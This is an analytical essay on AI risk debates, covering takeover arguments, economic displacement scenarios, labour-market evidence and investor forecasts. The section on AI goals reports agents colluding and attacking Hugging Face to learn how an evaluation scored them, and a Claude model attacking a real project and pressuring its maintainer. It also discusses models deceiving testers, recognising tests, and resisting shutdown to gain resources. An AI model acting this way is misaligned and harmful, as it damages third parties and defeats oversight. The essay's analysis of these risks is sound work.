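Jensen has also seen AI progress quickly at investing, which takes judgment, though his evidence covers only that one job at one firm. He runs Bridgewater's AI laboratory, and he said AI took two and a half years to nearly catch up with a system the firm had spent decades building from its investors' intuitions. He thinks that in a few more years AI may clearly outperform all of Bridgewater's human investors together. For now, he said, human intuition still has more weight in the firm's main fund and does better.

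Jones told CNBC that superintelligence would probably arrive within four years, because models were improving by between 25% and 500% every three or four quarters. That range is too wide to support his forecast. Over four years, it would mean anything from a rough tripling of performance to a more than thousandfold increase.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, rejects the claim. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) argued that nobody knows how to create superintelligent machines or whether they are possible. If they are, he thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are still many key innovations away, and making language models bigger "won't be nearly enough". He dismisses the answer that AI will make the missing innovations itself, calling recursive self-improvement a "rhetorical crutch" that futurists have used since the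 1960s.

The idea's age is a weak objection, because no program in the 1960s could do research on programs, whereas AI agents now write code and run experiments at the companies Newport is criticizing. His request for technical details is a stronger objection. Engineers who deliver 45 times as much code don't have 45 times as many good ideas, and a shortage of ideas could stall the loop.

Newport also points out that AI is much more than language models. He says the systems that beat people at board games or study proteins have very little to do with them. He means this as reassurance that slowing OpenAI and Anthropic would not stop progress elsewhere. But it weakens his first point, because researchers who find that language models fall short will have other methods to try. And a list of missing innovations is mainly an argument about timing. Even if Newport is right that people who expect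 superintelligence in 2027 are badly wrong, Jones's 20 years leave a lot of time for those innovations.

### Will it have goals of its own?

In this argument, an AI system has a goal if it keeps choosing actions that lead to some result and tries something else when it meets an obstacle. It does not have to feel anything. Developers build agents like this because customers pay for finished tasks.

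The doubtful part of the argument is that an AI would have an aim of its own. An agent normally takes its aim from a user's instructions and drops it when the task is over. People who worry about takeover reply that training cannot give a system an aim directly. It strengthens whatever behavior scored well, so a system may come to pursue a high score instead of what the score was supposed to measure.

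Something like this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that hundreds of agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had communicated and joined the attack, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation calculated its scores. The same month, during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and pressured the person who maintained it. The institute says no harm resulted.

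Jensen called the Hugging Face attack an important early sign of how AI could get out of control. He said models may find different ways to deceive their testers to pass the test, which is close to what METR found.

Newport blames the people at OpenAI. He says the company took a fairly common technology, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran it with poor containment because it badly wanted a good result. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the interstate in the hope that one will win a navigation challenge. He expects more "cyber mayhem" of this sort, but no catastrophe. In an interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, Kaplan also discussed the rogue agents and why he thinks the doomers are wrong.

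Newport and Jensen can both be right, because OpenAI was careless and the agents then pursued an aim that nobody had given them. Better containment would have prevented the attack, but it would not have removed the aim. July's events therefore support the claim that AI systems will have goals their makers did not choose, at least for the length of a task. They also give some support to the claim that nobody will correct a system in time, since both attacks began during tests that professionals had set up. They are not evidence that AI could defeat humanity; investigators were publishing reports on both incidents within months.

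### Would those goals be deadly?

Jensen imagines an extremely frustrated AI that is tired of deceiving its trainers and decides it could simply kill them. The argument doesn't depend on frustration, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a version without it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). A system will usually achieve its goal better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. People own the resources and can switch it off, so even a system with harmless aims could have a reason to get them out of the way. People could also die as a side effect, as in Russell's story about the oceans.

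However, an AI with a reason to want more resources would not necessarily have a reason to want all of them, and killing eight billion people to protect its power supply would take a great deal of work. Systems that learn from human writing and feedback may also end up with aims similar to human ones, and a very intelligent system might at least understand what people care about.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute's follow-up to its July test, shows that a model can know what people value and still act against it. Researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. The model attacked just as often, although when they asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. This result comes from one model in one scenario, with its usual cybersecurity safeguards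 switched off. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement less reassuring.

Of the five claims, this one has the least evidence. Attacking a software project to do well on a test is very different from wiping out a species, and no experiment so far connects the two. A superintelligence might also take control and leave everybody alive, which isn't what Jensen predicted.

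### Could it win?

In support of the argument, Jones told CNBC that if one program smarter than any human is linked with a million others, "we're going to have that big bang". People can't make a million copies of their best physicist, and training the next one takes about 25 years.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that intelligence is not the same as power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. Human brains have barely changed in thousands of years, but tools and institutions have made people vastly more powerful. They see AI as another tool that will make the people who use it more powerful too. They also doubt that any machine could be much better than trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, a machine could neither talk its way out of confinement nor outguess every government, two things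 it does in many stories about AI takeover.

This is a good answer to anyone who treats intelligence as magic, but it has two weaknesses. A system would not need to be unusually persuasive to design a virus or break into a power grid. The defense also depends on people having AI tools that reliably work for them. If hundreds of agents can join forces despite their developer's attempts to keep them apart, a government would be unwise to assume that its defensive agents would not join them.

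### Would anybody stop it?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can control AI without aligning it perfectly. Engineers already manage unreliable components by monitoring them, restricting what each program can access, and building in fail-safes and circuit breakers that cut off a system when it malfunctions. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect businesses to adopt AI slowly where mistakes could have serious consequences. A system that took instructions disastrously literally would fail at small jobs long before anyone put it in charge of a large one.

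One objection is that a clever system might behave well at small jobs in order to get a large one. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that deception happens, but they regard it as an engineering problem that better AI will help to detect. The record so far is mixed. Their precautions are sensible, and events in July showed that a leading company had not taken enough of them, so the essay is more convincing as advice than as a prediction. Adoption is also least likely to be slow at AI companies, where recursive self-improvement would most likely start. These companies already rely on agents for much of their work, while a hospital may take ten years to trust a new system.

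Jensen predicted that nobody would act before AI started killing people, and said that the longer people wait, the more hopeless it gets. He suggested slowing the industry down and making developers liable for crimes that their programs commit. Jones said that when somebody at his conference asked the four developers how they expected the safety problem to be solved, the consensus was that people would act "when 50 or 100 million people die in an accident".

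That answer is horrifying, but it does not predict extinction. An accident that killed 100 million people would leave almost 99% of humanity alive and, by the developers' own account, ready to act. For everyone to die, the first serious accident would have to leave people no chance to respond. The extinction case therefore depends heavily on whether AI failures grow gradually, so that people learn from each, or whether a system could hide its intentions until it was strong enough to win at the first attempt. Jensen does not seem certain which would happen. McIntyre reports him as saying that if a deadly process began, the people who created it might be able to stop it. If so, his conclusion does not follow logically, though it may still be likely enough to worry about.

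### A loss that nobody can win back

Jones argues that civilization has always innovated by building things, breaking them and improving them, and that this works only while the damage is small. With AI, he said in April 2026, one failure could kill hundreds of millions of people, if not billions. He does not claim to know how AI will turn out. "I'm not a tech expert," he told CNBC, but he said he had spent his whole life managing risk.

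A simple bet shows why he isn't satisfied with a good average. If a bet has a 95% chance of increasing a fortune by half and a 5% chance of wiping it out, its average return is 42.5%. People who each stake everything on it 20 times in a row will on average end up about 1,190 times richer, but 64% of them will have nothing and the rest will have all the money. The average is no use to somebody who has only one fortune. Traders who understand the problem bet only part of what they own, so that they can play again after a loss.

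The argument against staking everything applies in full only to extinction, Jensen's outcome, because no one would be left to rebuild. The figure Jones made famous is half of humanity, or 4.1 billion people. Losing that many would leave about as many people as were alive in the mid-1970s, and they could probably rebuild.

The principle also doesn't settle how much to give up for safety. Taken literally, it would forbid anything with the slightest chance of ending the world. Jones told CNBC that AI was "going to be really great too", so he needs some way to weigh the benefits against the risk.

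In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs economic growth from AI against the risk of extinction. In his simplest example, using AI makes people 10% richer every year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everybody. They can stop at any time and keep their gains. They should continue as long as the extra growth divided by the yearly risk, which is 10 here, exceeds the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. That second ratio is roughly six for an average person in the United States, judging by what people will pay to avoid danger, so they should start. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, and they should stop once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

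How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. Economists measure this with a number called gamma, and it makes an enormous difference:

| Gamma | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Chance that everybody has died |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (appeal fades slowly) | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 (appeal fades fast) | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

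People with a gamma of 1 would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. People with a gamma of 2 would stop using the technology after less than five years, even though it and its dangers are the same.

Paul Tudor Jones's 10% figure can go into the same formula. A 0.53% yearly chance of losing half of humanity gives each person a 0.26% yearly chance of dying, and six times that is about 1.6%. So people should go ahead, at least to begin with, if AI adds more than 1.6 percentage points a year to growth. If the disaster would kill everybody, the threshold is about 3.2 points. Rich countries usually grow by around 2% a year, so either increase would be a remarkable boom, but people who expect superintelligence generally expect more than that. Somebody could therefore believe Jones's figure and still want to continue developing AI without being foolish or greedy.

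Better medicine would strengthen the case for continuing. Charles Jones finds that even people with a high gamma should accept much more risk if AI also helps them live longer, because they are then weighing lives saved against lives lost. But AI would have to prevent about a third of the world's deaths every year for 20 years to save as many people as would be expected to die under Paul Tudor Jones's figure.

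These calculations count only the people alive during the gamble. Extinction would also prevent the births of everyone who might have lived later, and anyone who gives those people much weight will want to stop far sooner, or never start. Governments also have options between using AI and stopping. Paul Tudor Jones wanted regulation rather than a ban, and reminded CNBC's viewers that the United States had set up its Atomic Energy Commission within 18 months of the first atomic bombs. A delay spent on safety would only postpone AI's benefits, although people who die in the meantime would miss them. That loss is worth accepting if the extra time reduces the risk.

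The first step he proposes would not reduce the risk by much. He wants a law requiring a watermark on everything AI produces, with criminal penalties for knowing violations, so that people can tell what humans made. Watermarks might help with fake videos, but they would do nothing about a weaponized virus.

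## How could AI that works as promised damage an economy?

Paul Tudor Jones and Greg Jensen warned about AI that people misuse or lose control of. AI could also do serious harm by doing exactly what its owners want. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (CitriniResearch, 2026) gives the fullest account of how. CitriniResearch wrote it with Alap Shah of LOTUS, who had suggested the idea, and published it on February 22. It is written as an investment memo dated June 30, 2028, looking back on two terrible years. In this scenario, US unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak.

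The authors called this "a scenario, not a prediction" and gave no probability for it. They said they were certain that some of its events would never happen, and equally certain that AI would keep improving.

### The displacement spiral

The scenario starts with software. In its account, AI coding agents had become so good by late 2025 that a competent developer could copy the core of a typical business program in weeks. Customers use this to bargain with software firms, and one gets a 30% discount. Firms that charge per user also lose money when a client lays off 15% of its staff and cancels 15% of its licenses. ServiceNow, a large software company, responds by cutting 15% of its own staff and spending the savings on AI. Other firms with big office payrolls do the same.

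In the paper's scenario, companies keep buying AI even when their sales fall. One imagined company cuts its annual spending on employees from $100 million to $70 million and quadruples its AI budget from $5 million to $20 million, which lowers its total costs from $105 million to $90 million. A company in trouble has even more reason to do this, so the paper describes a loop with "no natural brake". In an ordinary recession, by contrast, builders who have built too much stop building, interest rates fall and construction eventually picks up.

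In the authors' scenario, output rises at first while wages fall. People who lose office jobs take worse ones, which pushes down pay for those already doing them. One product manager who earned $180,000 at Salesforce now makes $45,000 driving for Uber. Workers' share of GDP falls to 46%, from what the authors estimate was 56% in 2024. The authors call the result "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches ordinary households.

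Spending then falls, because the people losing their jobs used to spend a lot. By the authors' figures, white-collar workers hold half of American jobs but account for about three quarters of discretionary spending, the kind people can put off or do without. They estimate that losing 2% of white-collar jobs would cut discretionary spending by 3% to 4%. The damage is slow to appear in the statistics, since well-paid people can live on savings for six to nine months. In the scenario, a recession has begun by the second quarter of 2027.

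Debt turns the recession into a financial crisis. Private credit, which means loans to companies from investment funds instead of banks, grew from under $1 trillion in 2015 to more than $2.5 trillion by 2026, and much of it went to software companies. In 2022, for example, lenders provided $5 billion for the buyout of Zendesk, which makes customer service software, on the assumption that its subscribers would keep renewing. The firms that manage these funds also own life insurers and have invested the insurers' customers' savings in the same kind of loan. In the scenario, Zendesk's subscribers stop renewing and its loan goes bad in 2027. Regulators tell the insurers to hold more capital or sell, and markets crash that November.

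Mortgages are a much bigger worry, at about $13 trillion. A payment of $4,000 a month takes 27% of a $180,000 salary before tax, but more than all of a $45,000 one. These borrowers had excellent credit records and put down 20%, so banks had no reason to refuse them. In the scenario, by June 2028 house prices have fallen 11% in a year in San Francisco and missed payments are rising. The scenario does not include a full mortgage crisis, but it projects that one would bring the fall in shares close to the 57% of the 2008 financial crisis.

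### A $100 billion example

A small calculation shows what the middle of the spiral depends on. Suppose AI moves $100 billion a year from workers, who spend 90 cents of each dollar they receive, to owners, who spend 40 cents. The workers cut their spending by $90 billion, the owners raise theirs by $40 billion, and consumption falls by $50 billion. Several other things could happen at the same time:

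| What else happens | Change in total spending |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −$50 billion |
| Owners invest $50 billion of the money they don't consume | none |
| Firms pass half the savings on as lower prices, and customers spend 90% of what they save | −$25 billion |
| The government borrows $56 billion and gives it to the workers | about none |
| The workers find new jobs that replace half their lost wages | −$5 billion |

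If nothing replaces the missing $50 billion in spending, the damage spreads, because that money was other people's income. If those people cut their own spending by 60 cents for every dollar they lose, spending falls by another $30 billion, then $18 billion, and so on, with the total approaching $125 billion. Because each round is smaller than the last, the slump ends by itself unless firms respond to weak sales by replacing still more people, which would keep the spiral going.

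The scenario involves far more than $100 billion. Citadel Securities (2026) put AI investment at $650 billion, or 2% of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $32.5 trillion. If workers' share of GDP dropped by ten percentage points, as in the scenario, $3.25 trillion a year would move from wages to profits. At the same spending rates, consumption would fall by about $1.6 trillion, or 5% of GDP.

In the scenario, very little fills this gap. The big technology firms invest $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter in data centers, or $600 billion to $800 billion a year. That is at most $150 billion more than in 2026, less than a tenth of what is missing. The crisis depends heavily on owners with trillions in new profits finding very little else to invest in, but the scenario gives no reason why that would happen.

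### How fast AI could replace people

Citadel Securities, a trading firm, replied within days, objecting mainly to the speed of the first step. New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, and then level off once the remaining users have less to gain. Surveys showed that the share of people using AI at work every day was fairly stable. Citadel also argued that replacing office workers would take vastly more computing power than anyone was using. Demand would push up the price of computing, and firms would stop replacing people with AI on tasks where the computing cost more than a person.

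Expensive computing would slow the replacement of workers, but possibly not by much. In the scenario, an AI agent costs $200 a month and does the job of a manager paid $15,000 a month, so its price would have to rise more than 75-fold before the manager was cheaper. The $200 figure seems low for something that does a whole job, but even at $5,000 a month the employer would save two thirds. Expensive computing would also protect low-paid workers before the high earners whose spending the scenario is about.

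Adoption has also sped up since February. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a SIEPR review by Stanford economists, found rapid growth in every survey it covered, although the levels differ widely. The Census Bureau estimates that about 20% of firms use AI, while a household survey finds that more than 40% of workers do. Most firms still use it for only one or two functions, or only occasionally. Citadel may well be right that the change will take longer than two years, which would give people time to retrain or retire and governments time to act. But its argument gives little evidence of where the change will end.

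Citadel expects AI to eventually create new wants and new industries, as earlier productivity gains did. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that rising productivity would cut the working week to fifteen hours by the early 21st century. He was roughly right about productivity, but people chose to consume more instead of working much less. Citadel also compares AI to Microsoft Office, which people once feared would replace office workers.

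Citrini anticipated this objection. It accepts that for two centuries technology has created more jobs than it destroyed, and gives the example of cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and employed more tellers for twenty years. But it argues that those new jobs all needed a human, whereas AI is getting better at the jobs people would move into. Keynes's mistake shows that people will go on wanting things, but not that other people will provide them. This disagreement matters more than any other in the debate, and history can't settle it, because no earlier machine could also learn the new jobs.

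### The accounting objection

Pierre Yared, acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, disputed the middle of the spiral. He told Bloomberg that the report "violates some of the basic accounting in economics", according to PYMNTS's *White House Economist Rejects AI Doomsday Fears*. He said AI could either raise production, income and spending or fail to deliver on its promise. Citadel made the same point in more detail, noting that GDP by definition equals what consumers, firms, governments and foreigners spend on a country's output, so it can't keep rising while total spending collapses.

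This criticism of "Ghost GDP" is fair, because firms will soon stop making things that nobody buys. But it does not rule out the crisis, because real GDP in the scenario starts falling in 2027. Output and spending then fall together, as they do in every recession, and the national accounts still balance. AI can increase an economy's capacity while weak demand reduces its actual output.

Yared's two options also don't address who gets the income. White House economists had been more careful in a report the month before. CADE's *New US report links artificial intelligence to renewed economic divergence* says they acknowledged scenarios in which AI slows job growth because it mostly replaces workers.

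*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the "Engels' pause", a period around the start of the 19th century when British output per person grew but wages stagnated. The economist Robert Allen named it after Friedrich Engels, and he thinks the US and Britain entered another one in the early 1970s. This precedent supports the scenario's claim about wages but counts against its crash, since the British economy kept growing. The scenario also moves much faster. By Citrini's figures, workers' share of US GDP fell by eight percentage points in the fifty years to 2024, and in the scenario it falls by another ten in the next four.

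Citadel listed five conditions for a lasting slump. Adoption would have to speed up sharply, AI would have to replace nearly all labor, governments would have to do nothing, investment would have to absorb hardly any of the profits, and computing power would have to grow without limit. The second condition is too strict, because about 90% of the labor force still has a job in the scenario, and US unemployment reached 10% in 2009 for reasons unrelated to AI. The investment condition is much better justified, because the $1.6 trillion gap would shrink or disappear if investment absorbed more of the profits.

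The condition about governments depends on politics. To fill the gap with payments to workers, Congress would have to find about $1.8 trillion a year, or 5.6% of GDP. According to the scenario, Washington accepted deficits of 15% of GDP during the pandemic, so it could borrow that much for a year or two. Paying it every year would be harder, because the government raises most of its money by taxing wages. In the scenario, revenue is already 12% below forecast, and Congress is still arguing in June 2028 about a tax on AI computing and a public claim on AI profits. Economists have begun studying such options. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) considers long-term scenarios that include job losses and a larger share of income for owners, and responses that include changes to how capital is taxed and who owns it.

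### Krugman's objection and his exception

The Nobel-winning economist Paul Krugman accepted that AI might disrupt many businesses, but he was sure the investors' warning was wrong about the result. His main argument in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* was that productivity gains lower prices, so people who keep their jobs can afford more and will spend more. He could not think of a case in which technology caused an economic crisis by disrupting industries. Streaming wiped out video rental stores within a few years with little effect on the economy. The technology boom of the 1990s caused a recession only when it ended.

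Much of the scenario supports Krugman's argument. It describes at length how AI agents shop around for their users and destroy the profits of middlemen. The commission for a home buyer's agent drops from 2.5–3% to under 1%, which saves the buyer of a $500,000 house at least $7,500. Insurance and food delivery also get cheaper. The scenario focuses on the effects on DoorDash and the insurers, but barely accounts for the money their customers can now spend on other things. Krugman's argument is weaker when firms keep the savings from layoffs as profit. He pays little attention to that case because he thought the scenario did not stress the replacement of workers, although the loop it describes begins with it.

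He allows one exception. AI could cause a recession if the losers had so much debt that they cut their spending by far more than the winners increased theirs. He says there is no evidence for this, but he does not discuss the mortgages or the private credit, which are the authors' main reasons for expecting a crisis.

The scenario's figures suggest that the debts are less dangerous than they sound. A home buyer who put down 20% owes at most 80% of the price, so even after an 11% fall the house would sell for more than the loan. Banks would lose heavily only if prices fell much further or a great many owners had to sell at once. In the scenario, the largest private credit managers have between 7% and 13% of their assets in software. If a tenth of all private credit were in software and lost 42% of its value, as the Zendesk loan does, the loss would be about $105 billion. According to the scenario,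 losses like these should have been survivable, and they lead to a crash only because insurers are forced to sell. Such a crash is possible, but it would require very large job losses first.

### The fall in shares on February 23

The essay came out on a Sunday, and on Monday the Dow Jones index of 30 large American companies fell by more than 800 points, or 1.66% (Lichtenberg, *The week the AI scare turned real*, 2026). Linas's *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* reported that DoorDash fell 6.6%, the investment firm KKR 9% and IBM nearly 13%, and that 16 million people read the essay on the social network X. Bloomberg Government's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) described the week's dip as perhaps the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

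The essay was only part of the reason share prices fell. Krugman pointed out that the Supreme Court had just struck down most of President Trump's tariffs, that Trump had answered with new ones, and that investors feared an American attack on Iran. DoorDash and KKR are victims in the essay, so their falls look like a response to it. But IBM fell furthest, and it is not among the companies whose troubles the essay describes.

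Even if the essay caused the whole drop, investors did not come to believe it. If they expected the crisis to cut share prices by 38%, a fall of 1.66% would mean they had raised their estimate of its probability by about four percentage points. Some were probably just trying to sell before others did. Claudio Irigoyen, an economist at Bank of America, compared the selling to a bank run that starts with an unfounded rumor. The drop shows that investors were nervous, but it is not evidence that the crisis will happen.

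Better evidence for the scenario came that Thursday, when Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, announced that he would cut its staff by 40%. He wrote to shareholders that "intelligence tools" had changed how to run a company. Block's shares rose nearly 14% the next day. If investors reward layoffs like this, other chief executives have a reason to copy them, as the first step of the spiral requires. But Dorsey's explanation may be incomplete. SIEPR found that some companies blaming AI for layoffs seemed to be undoing pandemic over-hiring or freeing up cash to invest in AI.

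### What has happened to jobs

Paul Tudor Jones has warned of mass unemployment as well as mass death. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Such a warning could come true even if profits, investment and share prices all kept rising, because it requires only the first part of the spiral and a shortage of new jobs. Some skeptics now expect a milder version. In July 2026, as more than 200 economists and AI figures called for action on AI's disruption, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu told Guggenheim for *AI's Economic Reckoning* (2026) that AI would probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade.

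So far there is no sign of mass unemployment in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put the unemployment rate at 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier. For the rate to reach the scenario's 10.2% by June 2028, the number of unemployed people would have to rise by about 560,000 every month. However, the scenario does not include a jump in 2026, so a low rate that year does not disprove it.

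The low unemployment rate makes the job market look slightly better than it is. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reported that the labor force had shrunk by a million people in a year, and people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. But even if they had all kept looking without success, the rate would be only about 4.5%. The number of people who want a job but aren't looking for one also fell by 547,000 in November.

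Other details of the scenario are easier to check. Real wages fall through most of 2026 in the scenario, and actual figures for November appear to fit, with hourly pay up 3% in a year and prices up 3.7%. However, inflation of 3.7% is hard to reconcile with the scenario's shrinking spending. Software job postings also fall sharply by the end of the year in the scenario. Citadel found in February that postings for software engineers had risen 11% in a year, and SIEPR reported that postings for software developers were still growing faster than those for other occupations in the summer.

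SIEPR also compared workers by how much of their job AI could do. Since 2022, unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. If AI were already destroying jobs on a large scale, unemployment should have risen clearly more among the most exposed workers.

### The young

The best evidence of harm concerns people just starting work. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly payroll records from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider, to follow individual workers in occupations with more and less exposure to AI. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 16% relative to the less exposed, after accounting for changes at each employer. They found no comparable fall among older workers in the same occupations.

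Smith (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, reported that young people's employment in work exposed to AI was 19% lower by June 2026 than if it had kept pace with less exposed work, up from 15% a year earlier on the same measure. The number of exposed jobs held by young people may have fallen by less than 19%. For example, if their employment had started at 100 in both kinds of work and grown to 110 in less exposed work, it would have fallen to 89 in exposed work. The gap came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, and the losses were largest where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them. Young workers lost ground in jobs that depend on textbook knowledge, while experienced workers gained in jobs that depend on knowledge picked up through practice.

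One would expect that pattern if AI were the cause, but the researchers do not say it is. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of it was opening before AI tools were widely used. It is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and SIEPR cites two papers finding that hiring in exposed occupations began to decline between those two events. With extra controls for such factors, the drop among young workers becomes noticeable only in 2024. AI was much more capable by then, so it is a more plausible cause of the later losses than of the first ones.

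In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's household survey to study unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when a new class was looking for work. They found no unusual rise compared with graduates in earlier summers, older graduates and young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but had not been searching made the unemployment rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase in the same comparisons.

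Both findings can be true. A graduate who fails to get a programming job and works in a shop is missing from the first study's exposed occupations but counts as employed in the second. That would be a small version of the move down into worse jobs that Citrini describes. It is bad for the graduates, who lose pay and years of training, but much less dangerous to the economy than unemployment, and these graduates are not the people with big mortgages.

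Evidence from Europe is similar. In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. But fewer people were leaving permanent contracts too, and total employment at firms that used AI heavily did not clearly differ from that at other firms. A large Danish study that SIEPR cites found that AI had changed how workers spent their time but not their employment, hours or earnings.

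### What has happened to pay

Employers could also take the gains from AI by paying people less. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people asked Anthropic's Claude to do. It measured how pay changed after 2023 in the occupations that used Claude most, then subtracted the change in the others to remove anything that affected both groups equally. Real wage growth was 6.7% lower in the occupations that used Claude most, with no detectable effect on employment.

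This is nearly the reverse of the Stanford result, where the effect was on jobs and base pay hardly moved. The Stanford study followed young workers, while this one covered whole occupations. Its method also can't rule out that something besides AI hit the exposed occupations after 2023. Edlich and Slok work for Apollo, an investment firm that is one of Zendesk's lenders and so has money at stake in how AI affects companies. It's hard to see, though, how this finding would help the firm.

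If Edlich and Slok are right, employers are already keeping money that would have gone to workers, but these are not the workers whose losses drive the Citrini scenario. The effect was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter and 24.3% for service workers, while top earners showed no significant loss. They estimate the total at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million people, or about $4,800 each, which is a painful loss for someone on low pay. At the spending rates in the earlier example, the total loss would reduce American consumption by $14 billion, or about six cents in every hundred dollars.

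## Could the race to superintelligence destroy the value of what people own?

People's savings could lose value if companies succeed in building superintelligence, because it might make most other businesses unnecessary. Savings could also lose value if the companies fail, because so many people have lent and invested money expecting them to succeed. Leopold Aschenbrenner expects success, and Greg Jensen has warned about the effects of a disappointment.

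### What Aschenbrenner told his investors

Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on alignment. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for leaking an internal memo about the company's weak security, according to 虎嗅网's *周末两条刷屏内容都关于Anthropic，人类工作终结* (2026). He then published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay predicting AGI by 2027, and that November he started a hedge fund of the same name with a little over $100 million.

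His letter to the fund's investors, dated November 24, 2026, runs to 167 pages. "2027 might be the last year that feels vaguely normal," he wrote, in a line quoted by Landymore (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Says Superintelligent AI Is About to Make Gold Worthless*. Most of his timetable, which 凤凰AI研究院 (2026) sets out in *“AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷*, is close enough to check:

| When | What Aschenbrenner expects |
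|---|---|
| June 2027 | Anthropic's Claude does half of the company's research and development with no human help |
| November 2027 | The share reaches 95% |
| Late 2027 | Robots have a breakthrough like ChatGPT's |
| End of 2027 | AI does AI research better than any person, and OpenAI and Anthropic together have over $1 trillion of annualized revenue |
| 2028 | Superintelligence |
| Early 2030s | Robots may mine asteroids, making gold plentiful |

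Annualized revenue is a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. Anthropic's was $81 billion in October 2026.

He expects Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft, the drug maker Eli Lilly and about 400 members of the S&P 500 to lose most of their value on the way to superintelligence, and bonds and property to crash too. He estimates that superintelligence will create about $500 trillion of new wealth and destroy about $500 trillion of old wealth. The world would be no poorer overall, but anyone who owned only the old kind could be ruined. He thinks the *Mona Lisa*, for example, will keep its value, because no machine can make a unique historical object obsolete.

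By the letter's figures, all American companies outside finance are worth about $77 trillion, less than a sixth of the $500 trillion. Most of the loss would therefore have to come from property, bonds, gold and foreign companies. His arguments about those assets are much less developed than his argument about companies.

### From faster research to worthless companies

His reasoning starts with effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods. If a new method gets the same result from a third of the calculations, effective compute triples without any new chips. Aschenbrenner calculates that effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, roughly threefold from hardware and threefold from better methods. AI can already speed up the work on methods. He expects it to speed up hardware too from 2028, with AI designing the chips and robots building the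 data centers.

Of the $77 trillion, he counts $28 trillion of physical assets, such as factories, and $5 trillion of patents and other intellectual property that companies list in their accounts. The remaining $44 trillion, which doesn't appear on balance sheets, is what investors pay for things like skilled engineers, good management and knowledge that competitors lack. A superintelligence could supply all of these to anybody who rented it, and competition would then drive down the profits that companies used to earn from them.

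Nvidia is his main example. It employs many chip designers, and programmers have spent years writing for CUDA, the software that runs programs on its chips, so switching to another supplier is expensive. But the letter cites Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said that Claude took three days to get working on chips from Nvidia's rival AMD. The same job used to take dozens of engineers several months. If customers can switch in three days, Nvidia can't charge much more than AMD does.

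Aschenbrenner thinks Nvidia will still sell more chips over the next year or two than most investors expect. He also thinks TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the chips, could earn several times its market value before robots build better factories. But he expects these profits to stop after a few years, while today's share prices are based on profits continuing for decades.

### What five years of profit are worth

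A dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today, because today's dollar could earn a return in the meantime. Investors calculate how much less by discounting. If they want 8% a year, they will pay $5 ÷ 1.08, or $4.63, for $5 that arrives in one year, $4.29 for $5 in two years, and $1.07 for $5 in twenty.

At a discount rate of 8%, a share that pays $5 a year forever is worth $5 ÷ 0.08 = $62.50. If the company will last only five years, the share is worth only its first five payments, or about $20 today. Its price falls by 68% even though the company's profits this year and next are unchanged.

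| How long the company pays $5 a year | Value today at 8% | Fall from $62.50 |
|---|---|---|
| For ever | $62.50 | none |
| 20 years | $49 | 21% |
| 10 years | $34 | 46% |
| 5 years | $20 | 68% |
| 2 years | $9 | 86% |

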